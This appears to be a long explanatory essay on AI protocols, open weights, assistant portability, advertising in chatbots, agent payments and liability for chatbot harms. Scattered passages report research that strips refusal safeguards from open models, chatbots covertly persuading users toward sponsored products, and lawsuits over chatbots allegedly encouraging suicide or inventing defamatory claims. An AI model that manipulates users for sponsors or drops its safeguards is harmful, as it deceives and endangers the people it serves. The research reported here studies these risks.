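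Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google launched A2A in April 2025. Both companies have since given their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts software shared by competing companies. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation with Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block, and MCP was one of its first projects. A2A, which had been with the Linux Foundation since June 2025, joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, according to the latter's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). By then the Agentic AI Foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

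The foundation's board controls the budget and membership, but each project makes its own technical decisions.

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Individuals | Eight companies, with one vote each |
| Who has the last word | Two Lead Maintainers, who can veto any decision | A majority of the committee |
| How long they serve | For life | Until the committee adopts a new arrangement, due about December 2026 |

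The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project gives seats to individuals rather than companies so that no organisation can capture it. But under the project's rules, only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to its governance, and one of them, David Soria Parra, co-invented MCP at Anthropic and still works there. Anthropic therefore has more influence than the absence of company seats suggests. The main protection against abuse is the licence, which lets anyone copy the protocol and develop a rival version. As in Arthur's model, the threat of a rival weakens as more people adopt the original.

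Under Agent2Agent's charter, only Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM can vote. The others can outvote Google, but small developers and customers have no vote. Under the charter, this arrangement should last about 18 months from the project's founding in June 2025, and the same eight companies can choose what replaces it.

In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?* (Communications of the ACM), Vint Cerf and Ericsson's Mallik Tatipamula call for an "IETF for AI", with neutral registries for the names of models and agents. The Agentic AI Foundation does part of this job by hosting protocols from competing companies.

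MCP has spread much further than A2A. Model Context Protocol (2025) reported 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits in December 2025, and Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion in July 2026. Many downloads are automatic, so these figures don't show how many people use MCP. Support from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, which all compete with Anthropic's Claude, is better evidence that MCP has become the standard.

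Its design is less settled. The July 2026 version dropped the exchange of messages that used to open each session, so that any copy of a server can answer any request. Programmers who had relied on sessions had to rewrite their software, though the project promises to keep features for at least a year after deciding to retire them. The maintainers can evidently still correct a large mistake, which TCP/IP's engineers found much harder once the internet had grown.

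More than 150 organisations back A2A, but a long list of supporters is weak evidence that a protocol will succeed, as Microsoft learned with CardSpace. Actual use is stronger evidence. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to pass jobs to apps, and the Chinese messaging service WeChat is connecting to it so that people can send messages and make calls through the assistant.

### Cerf's case for precise language

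At a conference on 30 June 2026, Vinton Cerf predicted that AI agents will need formal protocols, even though they can read and write English. He argued that ordinary language is too ambiguous for machines that have to work together reliably, according to CircleID's *Vinton Cerf Retires After Two Decades at Google* (2026).

Suppose the shop's agent writes "Ship 50 kettles by Friday". The supplier's agent might take this to mean that the kettles must leave the warehouse by Friday, when the shop needs them to arrive by then. A2A does not prevent this mistake, because it standardises the task's number and state but the order itself can be an ordinary sentence. Vijoy Pandey, a Cisco executive whose group develops software to catch such failures, says in SuperDataScience's *Connection Is Not Cognition* that agents from different companies often exchange valid messages without agreeing on what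 they mean. His team found a misunderstanding in every multi-agent session it analysed, but this does not show how many of the misunderstandings did any harm.

The drawback of formal language is that people have to agree in advance on the terms for each kind of business. Companies have exchanged purchase orders in fixed electronic formats for decades, and these work well for standard goods such as kettles. But they cannot express a request that nobody anticipated, and handling such requests is a large part of the reason for using an AI agent. Cerf's argument for formal language is strongest for quantities, dates, prices and permissions, where a misunderstanding costs money. A2A messages can already carry structured data, so an industry could agree on precise fields for those items and leave the rest in plain language.

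### What a published model carries with it

Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Agentic AI Foundation, told Axios that companies want "the whole stack to be open". The foundation's projects cover instructions for agents, the program that runs them, and their connections to tools and to each other. None of these projects supplies a model, and Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models closed.

In late 2026 the best open models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed models on sale. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. The leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the full gap is larger.

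Supporters of open models often cite CERN's release of the web's code. Neither that code nor a published model can be taken back, but CERN's code mainly formatted and fetched documents, while a model may be able to break into computers. The web's code became valuable because everyone used the same system. A model is useful to its owner even if nobody else has it, so publishing one does much less to create a common standard. Published models are also harder to correct. Site owners install fixes to web software to protect themselves, but a criminal has no reason to replace a model that helps him with a safer one.

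The commercial case for open weights is that any company with enough chips can sell access to the same model, so none can charge much more than the model costs to run. Customers are also less dependent on one supplier. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT with almost no warning, and restored it for paying users after they protested. OpenAI could not have removed a copy stored on a customer's own machine. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to an AI company.

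Open weights also let outsiders examine how a model works. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that a single pattern in each model's internal activity largely controlled whether it refused harmful requests. They could not have done this with a closed model. But when they erased the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing, so the experiment is also evidence that a published model's safeguards are easy to remove.

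Retraining can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 removing them from Meta's Llama 2, and the largest version then refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests.

A company that runs its own model can at least watch for misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Claude's safeguards had not stopped the hackers, but Anthropic noticed them, closed their accounts and notified the organisations affected. If the hackers had run an open model on their own computers, no AI company could have noticed them.

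Defenders of open weights reply that critics should count only the extra risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that the right comparison is with what people can already do using search engines and existing models, and that most studies had not made it. OpenAI made a similar comparison before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained one to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, found that this version still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and judged that it added little to what other open models could do. This test is reasonable for one release but less reassuring over a series, because small additions can accumulate into a large one.

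Developers may be able to leave some dangerous knowledge out of a model. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models resisted attempts to teach them the material with up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text), though they could still use it if someone included it in a question. Filtering is much less promising for hacking, which depends on the same skills as ordinary programming.

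Anthropic and OpenAI recently found weaknesses in cryptography, and they could limit access to their findings partly because they control the models that produced them. But if Chinese models are as close behind as some estimates suggest, one with published weights could find the same flaws before the companies have replaced the affected cryptography in their own systems.

Restriction therefore mostly delays the spread of dangerous abilities, which is useful if defenders use the time. There is little reason to withhold a model whose abilities are already widely available, but good reason to delay one that can do something newly dangerous. However, an American rule requiring such a delay would not bind the Chinese companies that publish the best open models, and it would make American customers who want open weights more dependent on those companies.

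### Taking your history to another assistant

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let people download their past conversations. Methods for moving what one assistant has learned about a user to another are newer and cruder. Anthropic provides a prompt requesting everything an assistant remembers about the user. The user gives this prompt to a competitor's assistant, then pastes the answer into Claude. In March 2026 Google added a similar method to Gemini, along with a way to upload conversations from other assistants.

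This works without any agreed format, because a language model can read whatever another one writes. But the user cannot easily tell what the old assistant left out. The new assistant needs new permission to connect to email or a calendar, although a tool built for MCP can work with both assistants. The file may also describe the user's health, family and finances in a few pages, which would make it valuable to a thief.

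European data-protection law gives people the right to receive personal data they have provided to a company in machine-readable form and pass it to another company. Regulators interpret this as covering what people typed and records of what they did, but not conclusions the company drew about them. The law therefore covers a user's messages better than an assistant's summary of the user's tastes, though the summary may be more useful to the next assistant. The Digital Markets Act imposes a stronger duty, including continuous access to the data, but only for services the European Commission has designated. Its first list included no AI chatbot. California also gives residents a right to a portable copy of their data. None of these laws requires the new company to accept the data.

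Arthur's model is an argument for acting soon, because a company still trying to win customers has more reason to support switching than one that already has most of them. American telephone customers needed a law, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, to make companies let them keep their numbers when they changed provider.

### What the 1996 Act could not prevent

Of the three decisions, the one on protocols is closest to settled. Competing companies already support MCP, and a company that returned to a private format would cut its customers off from thousands of tools. Companies still decide whether to publish the weights for each new model, and there is no common standard for moving between assistants. But open protocols do not guarantee competition, as the rest of the 1996 Act's history shows.

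*Governing the AI transition* (2026), an essay from the Washington research institute Brookings, argues that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 did not stop the industry from consolidating. Before the Act, American law treated telephone, cable and broadcasting companies as separate industries. Digital technology let each offer the others' services, so Congress opened the markets to all of them. But a new telephone company still needed the wires into people's homes, which the established company owned. Congress therefore told the FCC to make the owners of such essential facilities share them, and the commission took more than 100 actions to carry out the Act. Large companies still kept buying one another, and much of AT&T, which an antitrust case had broken up in the 1980s, came back together.

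Brookings sees a similar danger in AI, where applications depend on models, models depend on cloud computing, and cloud computing depends on chips. A company that controls one layer can refuse rivals access, charge them more or favour its own products in the layer above. Brookings expects falling profits on models to push AI companies further into applications, where they will compete with their own customers. It proposes that an expert agency first guarantee access to computing power and models on fair and equal terms, subject to security and safety, and then oversee how companies use them.

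Computing power is the clearest example of a scarce product that an open one depends on. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to use. The model's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A widely used Nvidia chip of the time held 80 gigabytes and cost tens of thousands of dollars, and running the full model meant buying or renting at least nine of them. Training a competing model takes vastly more computing power.

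The comparison with telephone wires is weaker than it looks, because most homes had one telephone line, while several companies rent out AI chips and compete for customers. Google and Amazon both supply computing power to Anthropic, although both sell models that compete with Claude. Suppliers could stop serving competitors if chips become scarcer, but for now the main obstacle to getting computing power is its price, which a rule against discrimination would not lower.

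The Act's history also raises doubts about the remedy. Many companies that leased parts of the old telephone networks failed after 2000, and the lasting competition came from cable and mobile companies with their own networks. In 2004 the Supreme Court warned that making a company share its facilities can reduce everyone's incentive to build new ones. The internet better supports Brookings' argument. *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) points out that the ARPANET ran over telephone lines, whose owners had to serve customers without discrimination. Equal access helped there because the newcomers were building something the telephone companies did not offer.

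Brookings's argument applies better to the places where people find and install software. Apple and Google control the app stores on nearly all phones outside China, and Google also makes a competing assistant, Gemini. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give other assistants the same access to Android's features that Gemini has. The same month, Meta barred general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's service for businesses, which left its own assistant as the only one on WhatsApp in most countries. After European regulators objected, Meta offered competitors access for a fee. An open protocol would not have helped those competitors, because they lacked permission to reach WhatsApp's users.

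Assistants are becoming app stores too. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory listed more than 950 MCP servers in July 2026, and ChatGPT has a directory of apps that also use MCP. Anyone can build a server, but Anthropic and OpenAI decide which ones to list and which their assistants suggest first. They have good reason to check for fraud and poor security. A useful safeguard against the companies' control over listings would be to let people connect any server by entering its address, just as they can open a website that no search engine lists. Claude and ChatGPT already allow a version of this, though few customers are likely to look beyond the directory.

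## How AI assistants are paid for

A company that decides which tools its assistant suggests first could sell the top spot. How tempting this is depends on where the company gets the rest of its money.

OpenAI has the widest mix of income sources. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four: consumer subscriptions, contracts with businesses, fees from programmers who build on its models, and advertising. OpenAI has also tried charging merchants commissions. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, from September 2025 users could buy from merchants including Etsy and Walmart without leaving the chat, and OpenAI charged the merchants a fee. In March 2026 it began handing the checkout back to merchants, and the list it published that August does not include commissions.

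Anthropic makes its money mainly from business contracts and subscriptions. In *Claude is a space to think*, published on 4 February 2026, the company promised no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers, and no product placements that users had not asked for. It also said it would explain its reasons if it changed this policy. The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, which has far more free users to support. Perplexity began selling ads in 2024 but had moved away from them by early 2026, saying it feared losing users' trust.

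Google treats ads in search and in its Gemini assistant differently. Since October 2024, it has shown ads with AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and it matches them to both the search and the summary. About two billion people a month saw AI Overviews by mid-2025. Google also began testing ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, in 2025. But Search Engine Journal reported that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said there were no current plans for ads in Gemini. He thought people's trust in an assistant was more personal than their trust in a search engine.

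### Advertising in ChatGPT

Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive who had earlier run the Facebook app, published the company's rules for ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. Under these rules, ads would not influence answers, and OpenAI would label ads and keep them separate from answers. Advertisers would not see conversations, users could turn off personalisation, and OpenAI would not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spent on it.

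OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February with logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI ruled out ads near topics such as health and politics, and for anyone it believed to be under 18, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). People on the free plan could refuse ads if they accepted fewer messages a day. ChatGPT had about 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By 21 October the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

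At the end of August, OpenAI's ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is less than a twentieth of the company's total revenue rate at the end of 2025, and less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. Facebook earns many times as much from each user, so OpenAI has a lot of room to increase its ad revenue and a strong incentive to do so.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT chooses ads. One system writes the answer, and a separate one turns the conversation into search queries to find matching ads. A language model also suggests ads based on the conversation. Filters remove unsuitable ads, and an auction picks the winner and sets the price.

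ChatGPT's ad auction weighs bids by relevance. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. Suppose a hotel bids $5 and a campsite bids $3, but the system judges the campsite twice as relevant to the conversation. The campsite scores 6 against the hotel's 5 and wins. In a standard auction of this type, it pays just enough to match the hotel's score, or $2.50 a click. When advertisers pay by the click, OpenAI earns nothing from an ad nobody clicks, so it makes more money the better it understands what a person wants.

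### How a chat differs from a search page

People can reveal more about themselves to an AI assistant than to a search engine. A search for "mattress" reveals an interest in mattresses, while someone who asks an assistant why they keep waking at four in the morning may also mention a divorce, a bad back and an overdrawn bank account. ChatGPT's ad system uses the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, material from earlier ones. Meta has gone further in one respect by using people's conversations with its assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. It has done this in most countries since December 2025, leaving out subjects such as health and religion.

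An assistant could also promote a product in its own voice. Anthropic gives the example of a user who can't sleep. An assistant with no advertisers would go through the likely causes, while one that depends on advertising has a reason to look for something to sell. OpenAI says its design prevents this. According to Search Engine Land, OpenAI advertising executive Asad Awan said the model has no information about when an ad is present and cannot mention the ad unless the user asks.

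Paid material can still enter an assistant's answers through outside sources. *Time* magazine has published articles for AI crawlers that include information brands pay to supply. The IPA, a British advertising trade body, points out in *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar* that the "sponsored" label can disappear when an assistant condenses such an article into a recommendation. Perplexity has reportedly blocked the material.

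The hardest influence to detect would come from training. Developers improve a model by comparing its answers and rewarding the better ones, and they could count clicks or sales when judging which answers are better. The data would be easy to collect. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a set of human ratings of ads written into chatbot answers, records which of two ads people said they would be more likely to click. A model trained on such ratings could learn to sell without anyone instructing it to favour a brand. This could happen even if ads were kept below the answer, because some answers make people more likely to click on whatever comes next. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness, and no public evidence contradicts it, but outsiders would need to see its training goals and records to check.

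### Experiments with sponsored answers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how much a chatbot can influence real choices. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book from a large catalogue and could then keep it or exchange it for a dollar. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

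| What the person used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

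Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. The right-hand column shows the average percentage of each person's guesses that were correct, with anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero.

Persuasion mattered far more than position, and labels hardly weakened its effect, since the difference between 61.2 and 55.5 per cent could be chance. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still did much better than the search page. Steered people were about as likely as the others to prefer their book to the dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups.

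The books were free and the sponsored ones were no worse than the rest, so people had little reason to resist. They would probably check more carefully before buying a $900 refrigerator. Still, the results support OpenAI's decision to keep ads out of its answers, since a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did not do significantly better than search. The results are less reassuring about Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) explains that a user who clicks on an ad can open a labelled chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. OpenAI keeps this chat separate from ChatGPT's own answers, but it resembles the experiment's labelled chatbot, which persuaded more than half of its users.

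Models readily follow a sponsor's instructions even when doing so costs the user money. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test of 23 leading models in which most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after mild prompting from the operator. The paper's own, more hopeful finding is that a short request from the user for a comparison table stopped twelve models from making the sponsored recommendation. But users have to suspect a problem before they ask for the table. When Salvi and colleagues had chatbots try to persuade people without warning them, fewer than a quarter reported any bias.

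*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a small survey from April 2025 in which 31 of 48 people called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and two called them acceptable.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A longer experiment found much weaker effects. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told some voters' assistants to argue against those voters' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other voters had an ordinary assistant throughout, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

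Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, that is a shift of about 1 percentage point from the covert argument and 21 from the open conversation. The 1-point shift could be chance.

The covert assistant had few chances to raise the topic. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic questions on the home page, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Even if the whole effect came from that 60 per cent, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations for them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is also weaker than a full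 argument, and the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. In their separate test on attitudes to social media, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 after three weeks.

This is good evidence against multiplying the results of one-conversation experiments by a billion users. It is much weaker evidence about advertising. A political campaigner has to find a way to raise a subject, while an advertiser can wait for people who are already asking what to buy, as everyone in the e-book experiment was. Advertisers can also profit from very small effects. The most useful finding for judging ads may be how the researchers increased exposure. A company paid by advertisers could do the same by suggesting questions that lead towards a purchase, without changing its answers.

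### Hitzig's warning and OpenAI's answer

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI and helped write the 2024 proposal for personhood credentials, resigned as the ChatGPT ad test began. In an essay for *The New York Times* that week, she objected that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts because they believed it had no other agenda, and that advertising would reward OpenAI for exploiting what they had said. She also wrote that she did not consider ads immoral and that AI is expensive to run.

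Hitzig expected OpenAI's first ads to follow the company's rules, but worried that as its advertising business grew, it would come under pressure to override them. Hitzig thought this had happened at Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and a vote on changes to its policies. In 2011 Facebook settled a case in which the FTC accused it of deceiving users about privacy, and in 2012 it abolished the votes.

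OpenAI responds to this kind of criticism by saying that it wrote its principles before selling any ads and puts users' trust above revenue. In March it reported no effect on its measures of trust and said that few people dismissed the ads. These measures would detect ads that annoy people but are less likely to detect subtle steering, which most people in the e-book experiment failed to notice.

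OpenAI has noticeably changed how it runs ads in ChatGPT since it introduced them. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reported the original limits on where ads could appear, and *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one of the later formats.

| | February 2026 | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | No ads after ChatGPT makes an image | Tests of picture ads while it makes one |
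| What advertisers learn | Total views and clicks | Also how many people went on to buy or sign up |
| Choosing an audience | Topic of the chat, past chats and response to earlier ads | Also "custom audiences", a term advertisers normally use for lists of their own customers |
| After a click | The advertiser's website | In a US test, a chat with the advertiser's agent |
| Ads in answers | None, according to OpenAI | None, according to OpenAI |

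Advertisers count purchases by putting OpenAI's tracking code on their own sites or sending OpenAI their sales data. They still can't read anyone's chats, but OpenAI can now learn what some of its users do elsewhere, much as DoubleClick did with cookies. This doesn't break the January principles, but it fits Hitzig's prediction that the pressure would come after the launch. Anthropic made the same prediction that month, writing that advertising incentives "tend to expand over time".

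Hitzig proposed other ways to pay for free access or to limit the damage. Companies that use AI to replace workers could pay a surcharge that supports free users, as American telephone companies pay into a fund for rural service. An independent board could have binding power over how conversations are used, or users could control their data through a cooperative. The surcharge would need a law, because a company that imposed one alone would lose customers to its rivals, but a binding board would need only OpenAI's consent. OpenAI would give up the least revenue by agreeing now, while ads bring in a small part of its income.

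### The case for ads

Free access matters more for assistants than it did for most websites. Showing a web page to one more reader costs almost nothing, but every answer from a model uses computing power, so somebody has to pay for each additional user. Simo argued that ads would let people who pay little or nothing use better models with fewer limits. Sam Altman made a similar argument more sharply after Anthropic mocked chatbot ads in its Super Bowl commercials. According to AIChief, he called Anthropic dishonest, said it sold an expensive product to rich people, and claimed that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than Americans used Claude.

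Anthropic also has a free version, and it says it may introduce cheaper plans and regional prices. But it has not shown that subscriptions and business customers could support a billion free users. OpenAI has not shown that it needs ads to support them either, since its ads brought in far less than its other income. The access argument will become stronger if OpenAI uses ad money to raise the limits on free accounts in poorer countries, where few people can afford even a reduced subscription such as Go, which costs about $4.40 a month in India.

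### Code 402 again

Ads in an assistant also earn nothing for the websites it reads. A person who gets an answer from ChatGPT may never visit the page it came from, and the page's owner then loses any advertising income from the visit. Several companies have therefore returned to "Payment Required", the code that Berners-Lee reserved and nobody used.

Cloudflare began a trial called Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. A site sets a price per request, and a crawler that has not agreed to pay receives code 402 and the price. Cloudflare collects the money from the crawler's operator and passes it to the site, acting as the billing organisation the web lacked in 1995. The crawler has to sign its requests so that Cloudflare knows whom to bill.

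The payments company Coinbase had launched a more open version, called x402, that May:

1. An agent asks for a page or a piece of data, and the server replies with code 402, a price and an address for the money.
2. The agent signs an instruction to pay, usually in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar. It sends the request again with the signed instruction attached.
3. The server, or a company acting for it, checks the signature and collects the payment.
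4. The server sends the page.

The agent needs a funded wallet but no account with the site. A transfer can cost a fraction of a cent, far less than First Virtual's fee in the 1990s.

Very little money has moved through x402 so far. Its use jumped in October 2025, but largely because people were buying speculative tokens through it. In March 2026 the data firm Artemis put the total at about $28,000 a day across about 130,000 payments, or about 21 cents each, and much of that was testing or artificial activity. By August, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in about a hundred times as much.

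Agents weaken Nick Szabo's objection that a tiny purchase is not worth the thought it takes. If a model charges $1 per million tokens, it can read a 500-token description of a page for a twentieth of a cent, far less than a person's attention is worth. The user can set one budget, such as 50 cents for researching a refrigerator, and let the agent make the individual purchases. A language model can also make a fair guess from the task about what each kind of page is worth, so the user does not have to specify this in advance, as Szabo expected they would.

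Checking the bill is still a chore, because the agent cannot judge a page properly before paying for it and a dishonest site could split one article into twenty paid requests. Clay Shirky's objection also gets stronger, because an agent can find a free substitute faster than a person can. Payments by agents therefore look more promising for things that are hard to get free, such as current share prices or company records, than for ordinary news and opinion.

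The AI company may have to pay for the pages its agents read, because most users would rather pay a flat monthly fee. Each purchase would then reduce the company's profit, giving it a reason to steer its agents towards free pages. AOL's switch to a flat fee ended its payments to publishers for much the same reason.

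## Who is liable for AI, and who makes the rules

Some of an AI assistant's answers will hurt people. Suppose Lena, who has epilepsy, wants to stop taking her anti-seizure medicine. She asks a chatbot how to do it safely, and it writes a schedule that lowers the dose much too fast. She has a seizure and is seriously injured. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a similar real lawsuit, in which the parents of a woman who died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine.

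Whether Lena could make an American company pay depends first on Section 230, which protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided.

### Whose words are they?

If Lena had found the schedule in another patient's post on a forum, Section 230 would almost certainly protect the forum. A chatbot's answer is harder to classify because Lena wrote the question, strangers wrote the text the company trained its model on, and the model composed the sentences.

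Some lawyers think a chatbot's answer counts as other people's information. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* quotes Jess Miers, then a lawyer for an industry group, who argued that a chatbot's output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions its users may provide". The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists several decisions that would support her argument. Courts have protected search engines from liability for the search terms they suggest, and Google from liability for a search result that wrongly seemed to link a man to a child indecency case. If judges treated Lena's answer the same way, she could sue only the people who wrote the underlying text, whom nobody could identify and who may have written nothing false.

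Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote Section 230, take the opposite view. They say the law does not protect anyone who creates content "even in part", and that ChatGPT creates content by definition. Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested the same thing that February, during Supreme Court argument in a case about YouTube. A useful precedent is the case against Accusearch, a website that paid researchers to obtain people's confidential telephone records. A federal appeals court held the site responsible for helping to develop the information it sold, although others had gathered it.

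The authors' later opinion does not bind a judge, but the law's text supports it, because a service loses protection if it is responsible for creating the information "in whole or in part". Lena asked for a safe schedule, and the model supplied the mistake. A company could still argue that its model only remixes what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* counters with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words and patterns the speaker has met before, which does not excuse defamation.

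Some AI answers should still count as somebody else's content. EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) would protect a company whose AI only gathers existing information, as a search engine does, but not one whose AI fabricates something harmful. If the chatbot had quoted a clinic's web page, the company would have a good defence. Answers that mix sources are harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service describes a lawsuit over a Bing summary that combined facts about one man with facts about another, who had a similar name and had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Each fact came from somewhere else, but combining them created a new, false statement, so it makes sense to hold the company responsible.

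### Product liability and negligence

Even without Section 230 in the way, Lena would have to prove an ordinary claim.

| Claim | What Lena must show | The company's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design (product liability) | The chatbot was unreasonably dangerous, and a safer design was practical | An answer is information, and information is not a product |
| Failure to warn (product liability) | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or should have known about | A notice tells users that answers can be wrong |
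| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused an injury it could have foreseen | It tested the chatbot carefully, and Lena should have asked a doctor |

American courts have generally refused to treat the contents of books as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher of a mushroom guide after two readers picked and ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. Lena's lawyers would therefore focus on the software rather than the individual sentence. They could argue that the company should have made the chatbot refuse to write schedules for medicines that are dangerous to stop. But some patients cannot get an appointment with a doctor, and this safeguard would deny them advice that is usually sound.

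A negligence claim depends more on what the company knew. If other users had already reported dangerous schedules, Lena's case would be much stronger. Negligence is harder to prove when the injured person never used the chatbot. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

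### What judges have decided so far

AI companies have relied on Section 230 less than one might expect. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's April 2026 survey, *Artificial Intelligence Update*, found that most early chatbot cases depended on questions of product design, negligence or defamation.

The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in 2024, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. She found it plausible that the company owed its users a duty of care, because the risks of humanlike chatbots were foreseeable, and she treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will rule on the case.

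In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it over months of conversation. OpenAI denied causing his death, and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use. More families sued, and by December 2026 California's courts were coordinating 33 lawsuits against the company, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families don't yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

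Defamation cases have gone both ways. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT invented an accusation against a radio host. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact. The judge also found that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce such errors.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) let a similar case continue in Delaware. Robby Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, lists 22 false statements by Google's AI, including invented criminal convictions. Google argued that he had not shown who read them, what damage they did, or that anyone at Google knew they were false. It did not raise Section 230. Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether a claim could possibly succeed, so the ruling is a weak indication of who will win. Adams even accepted, for now, the chatbot's statement that it had given 2,843,917 users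 false information about Starbuck. That number is poor evidence, since chatbots do not normally have access to such records.

Starbuck's complaints to Google may matter more than Zeran's calls to AOL, which made no legal difference because Section 230 protected AOL anyway. Starbuck says he told Google about the problem publicly in 2023 and wrote to its legal department twice in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Because he is a public figure, he has to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored that possibility, and a company that has been warned cannot easily claim ignorance.

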